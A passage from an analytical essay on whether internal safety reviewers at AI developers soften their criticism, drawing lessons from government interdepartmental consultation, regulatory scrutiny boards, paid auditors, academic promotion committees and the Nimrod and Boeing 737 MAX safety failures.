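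Herrera and colleagues describe how the US Drug Enforcement Administration once divided money for investigations among its regional offices according to past arrests. This gave each office a reason to keep its leads and informants to itself, even when a drug network ran through several regions. In a safety review, an author team might similarly keep reviewers away from a project, or a safety unit might withhold a discovery until it can claim the credit.

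Their model doesn't cover excessive criticism, but they point to other research on contests in which competitors sabotage each other's output, and a review gives a rival a respectable way to do that. In the forbearance game, rivalry raises b because the author's loss becomes partly the reviewer's gain. This can be useful, since at b = 3 forbearance broke down and real faults came out. But the game assumed that every draft was faulty. A rival who gains by pressing objections whether or not the faults are real will also object to sound work, and author teams may learn to dismiss objections that later prove right. A long list of objections is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is independent. If she is acting as a rival, her objections should cluster on projects that compete with her own, and fewer of them should hold up under further testing.

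## What happens when government departments comment on each other's drafts?

Government departments comment on each other's drafts for decades, which gives them reason to go easy on each other, but they also compete for money and responsibilities, which gives them reason to be harsh. Unlike AI developers, they sometimes let researchers see their records. Most of the research covers German federal ministries and the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws. Political scientists did this research to explain how governments make policy, so it provides mostly indirect evidence about whether departments hold back criticism.

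### Checking a draft for harm to your own department

The standard account comes from a 1975 study of the German federal ministries by Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf. They found that a ministry usually shaped its proposals so that no other ministry had reason to object, a practice they called negative coordination. One ministry writes the draft, and the others check it only for harm to their own responsibilities, not for its overall quality. *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr, 1994) explains that the drafting ministry had little choice but to avoid objections, because the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries were in dispute. *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems* (Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert, 2016) still described negative coordination as the standard procedure among officials.

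Suppose a transport ministry drafts a plan for a new railway. The environment ministry checks that the route avoids protected land, and the defence ministry checks that it doesn't cross a training ground. If the passenger forecast is far too high, neither has much reason to mention it, because the transport ministry will be the one embarrassed.

The defence official may have said nothing about the forecast because they never looked at it, rather than to soften a criticism. But the file will record that two ministries were happy with the plan, and a minister who reads it may think they both judged the plan to be good. The same could easily happen at an AI developer. The legal team checks a release for liability, the security team checks that nobody can steal the model, and the infrastructure team checks that there are enough computers to run it. All three teams could sign off without anyone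 having checked whether the safety tests show what they are meant to show.

Soft criticism may also play a part. Scharpf and Mohr expect departments to stay out of each other's territory when the law protects it, when the other side has a formal veto, when they anticipate retaliation, or when they sympathise with each other. The last two are also the motives of reciprocal and friendly reviewers. *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (Scharpf, 1993) argued that such restraint works because negotiations take place inside a hierarchy or a lasting network of cooperation. The ties that stop departments from harming each other could also stop them from criticising each other, but this is an inference from the theory, and nobody measured it.

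A little arithmetic shows why ministries might ration their objections. Scharpf and Mohr suppose that proposals are scattered at random and that the ministries' interests are unrelated, so that each other ministry has an even chance of disliking any given proposal. With n ministries in total, the probability that nobody objects is:

1/2ⁿ⁻¹

If ministries had random interests and vetoed every proposal that went against them, half of all proposals would survive with two ministries, a quarter with three, and only one in 32 with six. Real ministries' interests aren't random, but a government in which everyone used every veto would soon stall. A ministry that needs its own bills approved therefore has good reason to object only when it cares strongly, and to hope that others do the same.

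Negative coordination takes little effort, since the author only has to ask who objects, and it prevents one department from solving its problems at another's expense. Mayntz and Scharpf worried less about weak criticism than about too many vetoes, which could block new ideas. Scharpf and Mohr add that if outside conditions get worse, purely negative coordination will prevent a response for as long as anyone is better off without it. The same could happen at an AI developer that discovers a new danger in a model already on sale, if restricting the model required the consent of the team that sells it.

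The alternative is positive coordination, in which departments draft something together from the start. Mayntz and Scharpf thought it the most desirable method and the hardest. Participants have to share information openly to find a better solution, but those who do are the easiest to exploit when the group divides the burdens. In computer simulations, Scharpf and Mohr got good results with moderate effort when a small group drafted together and then had to win everyone else's agreement, partly by compensating those who would lose.

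A joint working group doesn't guarantee that its members will work together. Radtke and colleagues examined three such groups in the German government, on climate adaptation, raw materials and immigration, using documents and 24 interviews from 2014 and 2015. The groups differed in how far they achieved positive coordination, depending on how they divided the lead and handled conflict. Radtke and colleagues argue that if one ministry holds the lead, it can write its own view of the problem into the draft unless others actively resist.

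Neither method protects people who don't take part. Scharpf and Mohr warn that a group of self-interested negotiators is even more likely than a single one to ignore effects on outsiders, because reaching agreement is already hard enough. The people at risk from an AI system are often outsiders to its safety review.

### How the Commission consults itself

Departments of the European Commission comment on each other's drafts through a formal procedure called the interservice consultation. Each department, or directorate-general, answers to one of the commissioners, the politicians who together form the College of Commissioners. In *The European Commission and the law-making process*, Sideri drew on interviews with officials between 2002 and 2005 to describe how the procedure worked.

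One department takes the lead on a file. If several claim it, the Commission President's personal staff decide. The lead department collects information from member states, sets up a working party and writes a draft. For initiatives with an impact assessment (an analysis of the options and their likely effects), the Commission's guidance, *Better Regulation TOOLBOX* (2021), adds steps before the formal consultation. A group of officials from several departments discusses the assessment, which then goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal quality controller.

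A head of unit launches the consultation and a director signs it. The draft goes to the other departments through an internal computer system, CIS-Net, with a deadline for comments. The lead department can disregard a comment when it revises the draft, but the commissioner in charge of the department that made the comment may then try to block the proposal in the College. After the Legal Service and the commissioners' staffs have approved the text, it goes to the College with the other departments' opinions attached. The College usually decides by consensus, though it can vote.

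A consulted department therefore has no formal veto, but it can threaten to escalate a disagreement, which gives it considerable influence in a body whose members dislike voting. Sideri notes that a director who faces strong criticism from other departments may stop an initiative to avoid a "war".

One of her interviews is the closest thing to soft criticism in this literature. A head of unit in the competition department said it was best not to put a disagreement with a colleague elsewhere in writing, because a written dispute hardens and can damage the relationship for a long time, and "you may need these people in the future". The head of unit preferred to settle things in private meetings.

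This is only one official's advice, and it concerns files that the competition department led. It is therefore about the department writing the draft keeping a dispute off the record, rather than a commenting department toning down its comments. But the official's reason is the same fear about future dealings that sustains forbearance in the repeated game, and the effect is similar, since someone who reads the file later will find less disagreement than there was.

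Career concerns may also make officials more cautious about criticising drafts. About 1,000 of the Commission's roughly 20,000 officials moved to another department each year in the 1990s, and Sideri found that a reputation as a "team player" helped people get posts. If an official criticises a colleague's draft, that colleague might be asked about her when she applies for a post the next year. Sideri mainly presents these moves as helping departments cooperate, because people know each other and understand how other departments work, but they could have both effects.

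Her interviewees also described many harsh exchanges. Heads of unit could send each other fierce notes, usually complaining that "you did not take me into account", which was about status as much as substance. The tone between directors-general was far softer. The competition official complained that everything the enterprise department would say was predictable, which made talking to it fruitless. This improved after the department replaced the person in charge and began to contribute knowledge of particular industries. The department had always been willing to criticise, but its comments became useful only when they told the draft's author something new.

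### What the consultation records show

Hustedt and Seyfried, in *Bureaucracy in the European Commission*, studied how the Commission's departments coordinate climate policy and how bureaucratic structure shapes officials' perceptions and behaviour. They concluded that everyday coordination there closely resembles that in national governments. If so, findings about the Commission and the German government can inform each other, although the study covered only climate policy.

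Larger studies have asked why departments take part in consultations. Finke's *Turf wars in government administration* (2020) tests two explanations on about 4,000 proposals that the Commission adopted and published between 2015 and 2017. One is that managers care about the quality of policy, so their departments contribute where they have something useful to add. The other is that managers care about turf, meaning their department's share of responsibilities, and contribute wherever a competitor might gain some. On politically prominent proposals, departments were more likely to contribute if they expected competing departments to take part too. They left technical, less prominent proposals to the most specialised department. Finke concludes that competition for turf is a significant motive.

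*Coordination inside government administrations* (Senninger, Finke and Blom-Hansen, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from almost 6,000 cases. It examined whether coordination follows direction from above or negotiation between departments, using computer analysis of texts to estimate each department's expertise. Concern about turf was the main driver of coordination, which supports the negotiation view. The two studies share an author and an institution, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

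*Inside the EU Commission*, by Finke and Blom-Hansen, uses the largest data set, about 28,000 initiatives from the Commission's CIS-Net system for 2012 to 2015, ranging from draft laws to action plans. They set out to explain coordination by how prominent an initiative was and how exposed the Commission was to outside pressure. Their conference abstract describes this design but gives no results, so it mainly shows how much material CIS-Net holds.

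Evidence that departments join consultations to defend their turf helps explain when they take part, but it doesn't show how candid they are. They may still criticise each other's drafts too softly, because turf protection can be a mutual arrangement. Radtke and colleagues describe it as one, in which each party shields its own area from interference by the others. A department can fight hard over who runs a programme and say nothing about whether the programme will work. It may even stay quiet about another department's bad forecast so that the other department stays out of its affairs.

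The result for technical proposals may matter more for AI safety. Leaving a technical draft to the specialists is efficient if they are good, but it means few outsiders read it. Much of what matters in a safety review is technical and dull to other teams, such as how the testers chose the cases for a monitoring program. If companies behave like the Commission, many people will comment on a widely discussed release, but hardly any on the design of its tests.

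Researchers have also examined what departments' comments contained in the Commission's consultations on climate adaptation between 2007 and 2018. Most were substantive. They dealt with the analysis of the problem, the objectives or the policy instruments, or tried to strengthen or weaken links to neighbouring policies. Comments about mandates or resources were rare. The overall pattern lay between negative and positive coordination.

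This counts against the strictest version of negative coordination, since departments did comment on each other's reasoning. It is less clear whether they were protecting their turf. They may have cared less about turf in this field, or they may have known better than to write "this is our job" and protected it through comments on substance, as an agriculture department might by asking for a softer target on water use. A count of topics can't separate these possibilities. It also doesn't measure severity, because "the objective could be clearer" and "the objective makes no sense" both count as comments on objectives.

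Consultation can change a draft. Princen, Polman and colleagues (2025), in *External pressure, bureaucratic politics and policy insiders*, compared 30 Commission strategies as they entered consultation with the versions the Commission adopted. Because the sample was too small for ordinary statistics, they used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They found three combinations that could lead to substantial change, one involving pressure from outside the Commission, one involving bureaucratic politics, and one involving the dynamics among policy insiders.

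So the procedure does have an effect, though there is no single way to ensure that it does. Large changes don't always mean that critics found real faults, since a draft can also change because a powerful department wanted something. A draft may go through unchanged because it was excellent, because the departments had settled everything by telephone beforehand, or because nobody cared.

No study of interservice consultation seems to have directly measured reciprocity, by checking whether a department goes easier on another after receiving gentle comments from it. None seems to have graded the severity of comments or compared what officials wrote with what they privately thought. The records show which departments took part in which files over several years, so researchers could make at least a first attempt at measuring reciprocity. Even a complete log would not include disagreements that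 officials deliberately left unwritten.

### When the other ministry belongs to another party

In coalition governments, by contrast, rival parties run some of the ministries involved. A minister who drafts a bill alone can tilt it towards her own party and away from what the coalition agreed. Her partners can try to stop her in parliament, or involve one of their own ministries while her officials are still writing the bill.

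Klüser, Schmuck and Sieberer (2024), in *Colleagues or adversaries*, studied when the second happens, using about 3,000 German government bills from 1976 to 2013. Every minister whose ministry took part in drafting signs the bill, so they read the signatures and recorded whether both coalition parties appeared. They also measured how far responsibility for each policy area was split between the parties. If p₁ and p₂ are the two parties' shares of the ministerial working units that deal with an area, the measure is:

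1/(p₁² + p₂²)

It equals 1 if one party holds all the units, 2 if two parties hold half each, and about 1.5 if they split the units 80 to 20.

The average probability that both parties took part was 31% when overlap was low (the 25th percentile) and nine percentage points higher when it was high (the 75th percentile). The effect also depended on risk, which Klüser and colleagues defined as the parties' disagreement on the subject multiplied by its importance to the lead minister's party. Moving from low to high overlap raised the probability by about five points on bills without risk and by almost three times as much on very risky bills. The researchers also expected coalitions to find it easier to impose a partner on weak ministers than on party leaders, but the evidence for that disappeared once they took risk into account.

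In the forbearance game, the seriousness of a fault made no difference unless the units themselves bore the consequences. Here, attention does rise with the stakes, because the rival party stands to lose if a minister goes unchallenged. This is probably the best evidence in this literature that rivalry produces more scrutiny where more is at stake. It isn't evidence of tougher comments, because a signature shows only that a ministry took part, which the coalition may have required. The data don't show whether its officials read the draft closely or what they said about it.

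The stakes are also political. Klüser and colleagues describe a 2013 law on measurement standards for which five ministries, divided between both parties, shared responsibility. Ministries from different parties did not draft it together, because the parties held similar views on economic policy and neither had mentioned the subject in its manifesto. A law the same year on equal tax treatment for civil partners was fiercely contested, and overlapping responsibilities helped get that bill drafted. Political rivalry would not have helped expose a dangerous technical error in the measurement law.

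Klüser and colleagues also explain why rivals might prefer to argue at this stage. The argument is private, so the responsible minister can accept a correction without losing face. This is a fair point in favour of internal review generally, but the same privacy makes it harder for anyone else to find out what the objection was.

### A gatekeeper with no drafts of its own

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews all draft impact assessments and some evaluations of existing laws. According to the Commission, the Board has nine members: a director-general as chair, four senior officials and four experts from outside the Commission. They work for the Board full-time, have no other policy responsibilities, and serve a single three-year term, which the Commission can extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances.

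These rules relieve several of the pressures on reviewers. The members write no policy proposals, so a department they have offended cannot retaliate against their drafts. They cannot seek another term. They must also judge the quality of the whole assessment, whereas a consulted department may look only for harm to itself.

These safeguards don't fully protect the members' independence. Five of the nine members are Commission officials, who will presumably want good posts when their three years are up, perhaps in a department whose work they have just criticised. The non-renewable term may even make this worse, since every member has to think about the next job. The four outside experts may have less to fear, depending on where they hope to work next.

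The Board can also hold up an initiative. An initiative with an impact assessment needs a positive opinion, with or without reservations, before it can go to the College. After a negative opinion, the department must revise the assessment and resubmit it. If the Board rejects it twice, only the Vice-President for Inter-institutional Relations and Foresight may still put the initiative to the College, so politicians can overrule the Board only through a named individual. The Board's opinion stays with the proposal throughout, and the Commission publishes it after adopting the proposal. However, a negative opinion on an evaluation of an existing law does not stop the department from publishing the evaluation.

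Senninger and Blom-Hansen (2021), in *Meet the critics*, tested whether the Board matters. They analysed 673 of its opinions by computer and compared almost 100 draft proposals with their final versions. They call the Board an "active watchdog" and conclude that departments take it seriously. Comparing drafts with final texts is much more informative than counting approvals, because it can show whether departments revised their drafts after criticism. But it can't show what the drafts would have looked like without the Board. Departments that expect a strict review may fix the worst faults before submitting, and the comparison would then miss some of the Board's effect. Others may make changes that satisfy the Board without improving the analysis.

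Senninger and Blom-Hansen describe the Board as "semi-independent", while the Commission calls it independent. "Semi-independent" seems right, because the Board sits inside the Commission, and its chair and half of its other members come from the Commission's senior staff. This also makes the Board a relevant model for AI developers, whose internal reviewers could have a similar status.

### Why a high pass rate is hard to read

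The British equivalent is the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence and analysis behind government departments' proposals for regulation. By June 2026 it had examined 122 assessments under the rules introduced in 2023. Only six ended with a red rating, meaning not fit for purpose, according to the committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026). The 95% pass rate might mean that departments do excellent work or that the committee is too lenient.

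Departments' first submissions were often poor. Only 70% passed. Another 28% (about 34) drew a formal notice of concern, and the remaining 2% (two or three) got a red rating immediately because the department had already published the assessment. Only six assessments were red at the end, so roughly 30 of the 34 that drew notices later passed.

The Department for Transport did best, with one in seven of its first submissions not fit for purpose, compared with half of the Home Office's and 60% of the housing ministry's. The committee compared only departments with at least five submissions, so some of these percentages may be based on small numbers. The committee's decision to publish such figures suggests that it was not lenient from the start.

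What happened between the notice and the pass is less certain. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026) says the committee gives detailed feedback and works with the department until the weaknesses are gone. It cites assessments of free trade agreements, which often played up the opportunities and neglected costs and risks until the committee worked with the trade analysts. This is plausible, but it is the committee's account of its own usefulness. A reviewer who has spent weeks helping to fix a document may find it hard to fail the result. The pass rate would be the same whether departments had fixed their assessments or the committee had given up asking for changes.

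An assessment can also pass with an inadequate monitoring plan. The committee separately grades the scorecard that sets out a regulation's effects and the plan for monitoring it afterwards, but neither grade affects the overall rating. It rated 80% of scorecards and 84% of plans good or satisfactory. It rated the rest weak or very weak, which it defines as giving decision-makers inadequate support.

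The Regulatory Policy Committee, unlike the Commission's Board, can't stop a proposal. On 11 August 2026 it gave a red rating to the Home Office's assessment of the Immigration and Asylum Bill, and published it. The committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) explains that the rating is advisory and that the department may proceed. Reviewers who can't block a bill may find it easier to be blunt, because a failing rating does less damage, but the bill can then go ahead despite their criticism.

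If an AI developer reported a 95% approval rate for its safety reviews, outsiders would learn very little without also knowing how many submissions failed at first and what changed before those passed.

### What an AI developer can learn from ministries

There is little evidence that government departments soften their criticism of each other's drafts. It consists mainly of one official's advice to keep disputes off paper and a theory that retaliation and sympathy discourage harsh comments. There is more evidence of rivalry, covering thousands of consultations and about 3,000 bills, but it only records who took part. Neither body of work shows how frank the comments were. The safest conclusion is that departments pay attention when their own responsibilities or their rivals are involved.

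That pattern probably carries over to companies, because specialised units with limited time are enough to produce it. A developer should therefore treat an approval from its legal or security team as covering only the question that team asked. If nobody's job is to judge the safety case as a whole, more signatures won't make up for that. The dissenter in OpenAI's September guidelines has that job, as does a body like the Regulatory Scrutiny Board for the analysis it reviews.

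Rivalry is likely to carry over less well to AI developers. Coalition parties face the voters separately, and one can gain from stopping the other's bill. Teams at an AI developer may compete, but their members usually own shares in the same company, so they all lose when a launch is delayed. A team might be glad to expose a fault in a rival team's research project but keep quiet about one that would delay the year's main product.

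Companies also reorganise much faster than governments do. A ministry can expect to deal with the same departments for decades, while a safety team may be disbanded within a year. That should give the team less reason to go easy on other teams' work, but a team that fears being broken up also has more reason to avoid making enemies, so frequent reorganisation could make reviewers either more or less lenient.

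The most worrying difference between governments and AI developers is in who represents outsiders. A government has ministries for health and the environment, so a proposal that would poison a river conflicts with some ministry's responsibilities and will probably draw an objection even under negative coordination. At an AI developer, the safety unit may be the only one whose responsibilities include harm to people outside the company. If it softens its criticism, the other units can all check the draft conscientiously for harm to themselves and find nothing wrong.

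## Do auditors and inspectors report less when they depend on those they check?

In India, researchers found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported illegal pollution as legal. They checked the auditors' reports by having someone else measure the same chimneys a few days later. Consultation records don't allow a similar check. Nobody has an independent measure of how bad a draft was, so the records can't show whether a department's comments were milder than the draft deserved.

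Checkers can be tied to the people they check by more than a fee. Researchers have also studied auditors who return to the same factory, professors who judge their former students, and scientists who judge research close to their own. Two inquiries into air disasters examined situations closer to a safety sign-off. They can trace what people knew and approved, but they start from cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often the same ties did no harm.

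### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different rules would make these auditors more truthful.

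Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements. The existing rules looked fairly strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

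The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

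Late in the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than engineers' readings to show compliance.

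The new rules shrank that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same plants.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so each firm could be compared with itself. These firms' reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. This is evidence against the explanation that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms. A stricter within-firm comparison, using the difference between each auditor's reading and the engineer's, found an effect in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

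Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new rules. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked severe punishment.

Duflo and colleagues assigned the plants at random, so they could show that the new rules caused the improvement, but not which rule did, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the rules depend on each other. For instance, if a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally checks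 the readings.

Most of this misconduct was cruder than softening criticism, since an auditor who invents a reading without visiting the chimney has no judgement to soften. The auditors even missed some very low readings, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring properly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people do honest work when nobody checks it than about how they word awkward findings.

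### Auditors who have been there before

Companies that buy from distant factories often rely on private auditors to find out whether suppliers follow a code of conduct, and they usually have no second measurement to compare with the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined what affects the number of violations these auditors report.

Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had been to that supplier before, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer.

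The finding about payment fits the evidence from Gujarat. The finding about return visits may matter more for AI developers, where the same few people are likely to review one team's models repeatedly. A returning auditor could become lenient because she is friends with a manager or needs his cooperation, or because habit stops her noticing a blocked fire exit that she let pass last time.

A more innocent explanation is that factories may fix what the first audit uncovered, so the second finds less whoever carries it out. The most informative comparison is therefore between returning and new auditors at factories with similar audit histories. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because auditors were not assigned to factories at random. For example, a buyer might send a familiar auditor to a factory it already trusts.

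The results for training are a reason not to treat every short list of violations as a sign of leniency. An inexperienced auditor may report little because she doesn't know where to look. If an AI developer replaced a long-serving reviewer with a stranger who had never run a dangerous-capability test, the faults the new reviewer missed through ignorance might outnumber the extra ones she reported through candour.

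### Professors who judge people they know

Spain's system for promoting academics came closer to an experiment, because a lottery chose each promotion committee from the eligible professors in the discipline. Chance therefore decided whether a candidate had a connection on the committee. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) used this lottery to measure how much a connection affected a candidate's chances of promotion, with data on about 30,000 candidacies before roughly 1,000 committees.

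Suppose two equally good candidates each have a former doctoral adviser among the eligible professors, and the lottery puts only one of the advisers on the committee. If candidates whose advisers are drawn do better on average over thousands of such draws, the adviser's presence must be the cause. Simply comparing well-connected and poorly connected candidates would have given much weaker evidence, since good researchers probably also make more connections.

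In a 2012 working paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues estimated that having a co-author or adviser on the committee helped a candidate as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. A weaker connection, such as someone who had examined the candidate's doctoral thesis, helped about a quarter as much. Spanish universities had conflict-of-interest rules, but the authorities seldom applied them, so people very close to a candidate could take part.

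A friend may vote for a candidate out of bias, or because the friend knows of excellent work under way that the CV doesn't yet show. If friends have this knowledge, the candidates they help to promote should turn out well. In a later draft, Zinovyeva and Bagues found that promoted candidates with weak connections did go on to be more productive than others who won promotion. Candidates promoted with the help of a strong connection had worse research records, both before and after. Zinovyeva and Bagues conclude in the published paper that bias outweighed any benefit from better information when evaluators were candidates' advisers, colleagues or co-authors.

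Most advisers don't depend on their former students for jobs, computing time or test logs, so friendship or loyalty seems a more likely reason for the advantage they gave those students than fear of retaliation. A company could therefore remove every practical dependence between a reviewer and an author team and still get favourable reviews of old friends' work.

The main weakness of this evidence for safety review is that the evaluators were deciding promotions, and voting for a friend isn't the same as staying silent about a danger. Research output is also an imperfect measure of merit, since a good teacher with few publications may deserve promotion. The problem might be worse in safety review, because approving a weak safety case disappoints nobody in the room, whereas a committee that promotes a weak candidate will often pass over a stronger one, whose supporters may protest.

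### When the most partial reviewer also knows the most

Insisting on reviewers with no ties to the work they judge could make decisions worse, because it could exclude people with useful expertise. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied reviewers who assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. They were better at judging projects in their own area, but also more biased about them. On balance, the benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias.

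An expert's high score might reflect either knowledge or partiality, so the two effects are hard to separate. Li did this partly by comparing applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. In the appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, she checked that these groups of applicants were of similar quality. If permanent members have more influence on the committee, and applicants they have cited do better than equally good applicants cited by temporary members, quality can't explain the difference.

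She measures intellectual closeness, so a reviewer who cites an applicant may count as close without ever having met them. The Spanish study included people who had supervised a candidate or written papers with one, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Both suggest that a moderately close reviewer can be useful, though the Spanish results suggest that this stops being true when the tie is very close.

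Some invented numbers show where the balance might tip. Suppose a model has a true risk of 10 on some scale, and the rules forbid the next step above 8. Each reviewer's estimate varies around an average with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Call the average amount by which a reviewer underestimates the risk b, for bias, and the spread of her estimates s, which is smaller for an expert. The risk exceeds the limit by 2, so the chance that the reviewer wrongly passes the model is:

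Φ((b − 2)/s)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The table's last column gives the chance that the same reviewer blocks a safe model with a true risk of 6.

| Illustration | b | s | Passes the dangerous model | Blocks the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial outsider with little expertise | 0 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Slightly partial expert | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
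| Strongly partial expert | 2 | 1 | 50% | Almost never |

The slightly biased expert is less likely than the outsider to pass a dangerous model or block a safe one. Once her bias exceeds about 1.3, she becomes more likely than the outsider to pass the dangerous model, though she still almost never blocks a safe one. An author team would probably call her an excellent reviewer, since she understands the work and never delays it without cause.

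Li's conclusion may also apply poorly to safety review because grant reviewers compare many projects. If every reviewer exaggerated the merits of every application by the same amount, the best ones would still win. A safety reviewer has to decide whether one model is above or below a limit, so even a constant bias changes some decisions. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a funder that picks a slightly worse project loses some good research, while a developer that passes a dangerous model may harm people who had no part in the decision.

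Li thinks partiality can do harm besides leading to poor decisions. In an interview with the American Economic Association, she said that a "clubby" field may discourage outsiders from entering. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if new employees conclude that only the author team's friends are listened to in reviews.

### An independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry published by the British government, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the accident was avoidable. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that he blamed the Ministry of Defence, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the defence company QinetiQ, and criticised ten individuals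 by name.

Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems drew up the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case and the ministry's own Nimrod project team drew up the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this work was the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors and missing the key dangers. QinetiQ nevertheless endorsed it.

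In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". It made the danger easier to see, but the safety case still failed to deal with it.

QinetiQ was an independent adviser, but the ministry was a customer that a defence company would want to keep, and the ministry's own team had written part of the safety case. Rejecting the case would have meant telling this customer that its own work was poor. An AI developer's safety unit could face the same difficulty if it reviewed a safety case that a senior executive had helped to write.

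It is less clear how much this relationship contributed to the failure. In the passages quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism" for the state of the safety case and held QinetiQ partly responsible. Only a cynical adviser would have softened its criticism, since an incompetent or complacent one may not have noticed the errors. An inquiry also can't rerun the review with an adviser who wanted no further business from the ministry, so the commercial tie remains a plausible but unproven cause.

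QinetiQ's involvement may also have made matters worse by reassuring others. BAE Systems and the ministry's team could each have assumed that an independent company would catch whatever they had missed. If QinetiQ did little checking, listing it in the file would have been more dangerous than listing no independent reviewer. This too is an inference, but it applies directly to developers that plan to add more reviewers.

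The government's response suggests that it saw a structural problem. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent Military Airworthiness Authority under a senior officer.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Of the people in these cases, Boeing's authorised representatives most resemble an AI developer's internal reviewers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets these employees check on its behalf that an aircraft meets safety rules. They have a duty to the regulator, but Boeing employs both them and the designers whose work they judge.

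Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle at which the wings meet the air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure into how the aircraft won approval.

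In 2015, an authorised representative at Boeing asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing still delivered the 737 MAX with that weakness. Business Jet Traveler reported that representatives also raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but didn't pass them to the FAA, and that Boeing failed to make adequate design changes.

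These representatives raised the problem with colleagues but didn't tell the regulator. They may have feared for their careers, or a designer may have given them an answer that seemed reasonable. The committee blamed "inherent conflicts of interest", which fits the first explanation better, but the representatives' behaviour is consistent with either.

Boeing had other reasons to keep attention away from MCAS. A company email from 2013 warned that presenting it as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote to other members of Congress that Boeing had justified the request by claiming that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. MCAS activated within the normal range on both fatal flights.

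The FAA approved the removal in 2016 and certified the aircraft in March 2017. The committee concluded that Boeing's chief project engineer for the 737 MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Greater independence would not fix that failure of sign-off, because someone who doesn't understand a system can identify few problems to object to.

Boeing also knew from its own test pilot that taking ten seconds to respond to MCAS could be catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the test result with the FAA.

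The best evidence of pressure on the representatives is a survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016. The New Daily (2020) reported that 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". DeFazio and Larsen added that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. The employees answered almost two years before the first crash, so it couldn't have influenced how they described their experience.

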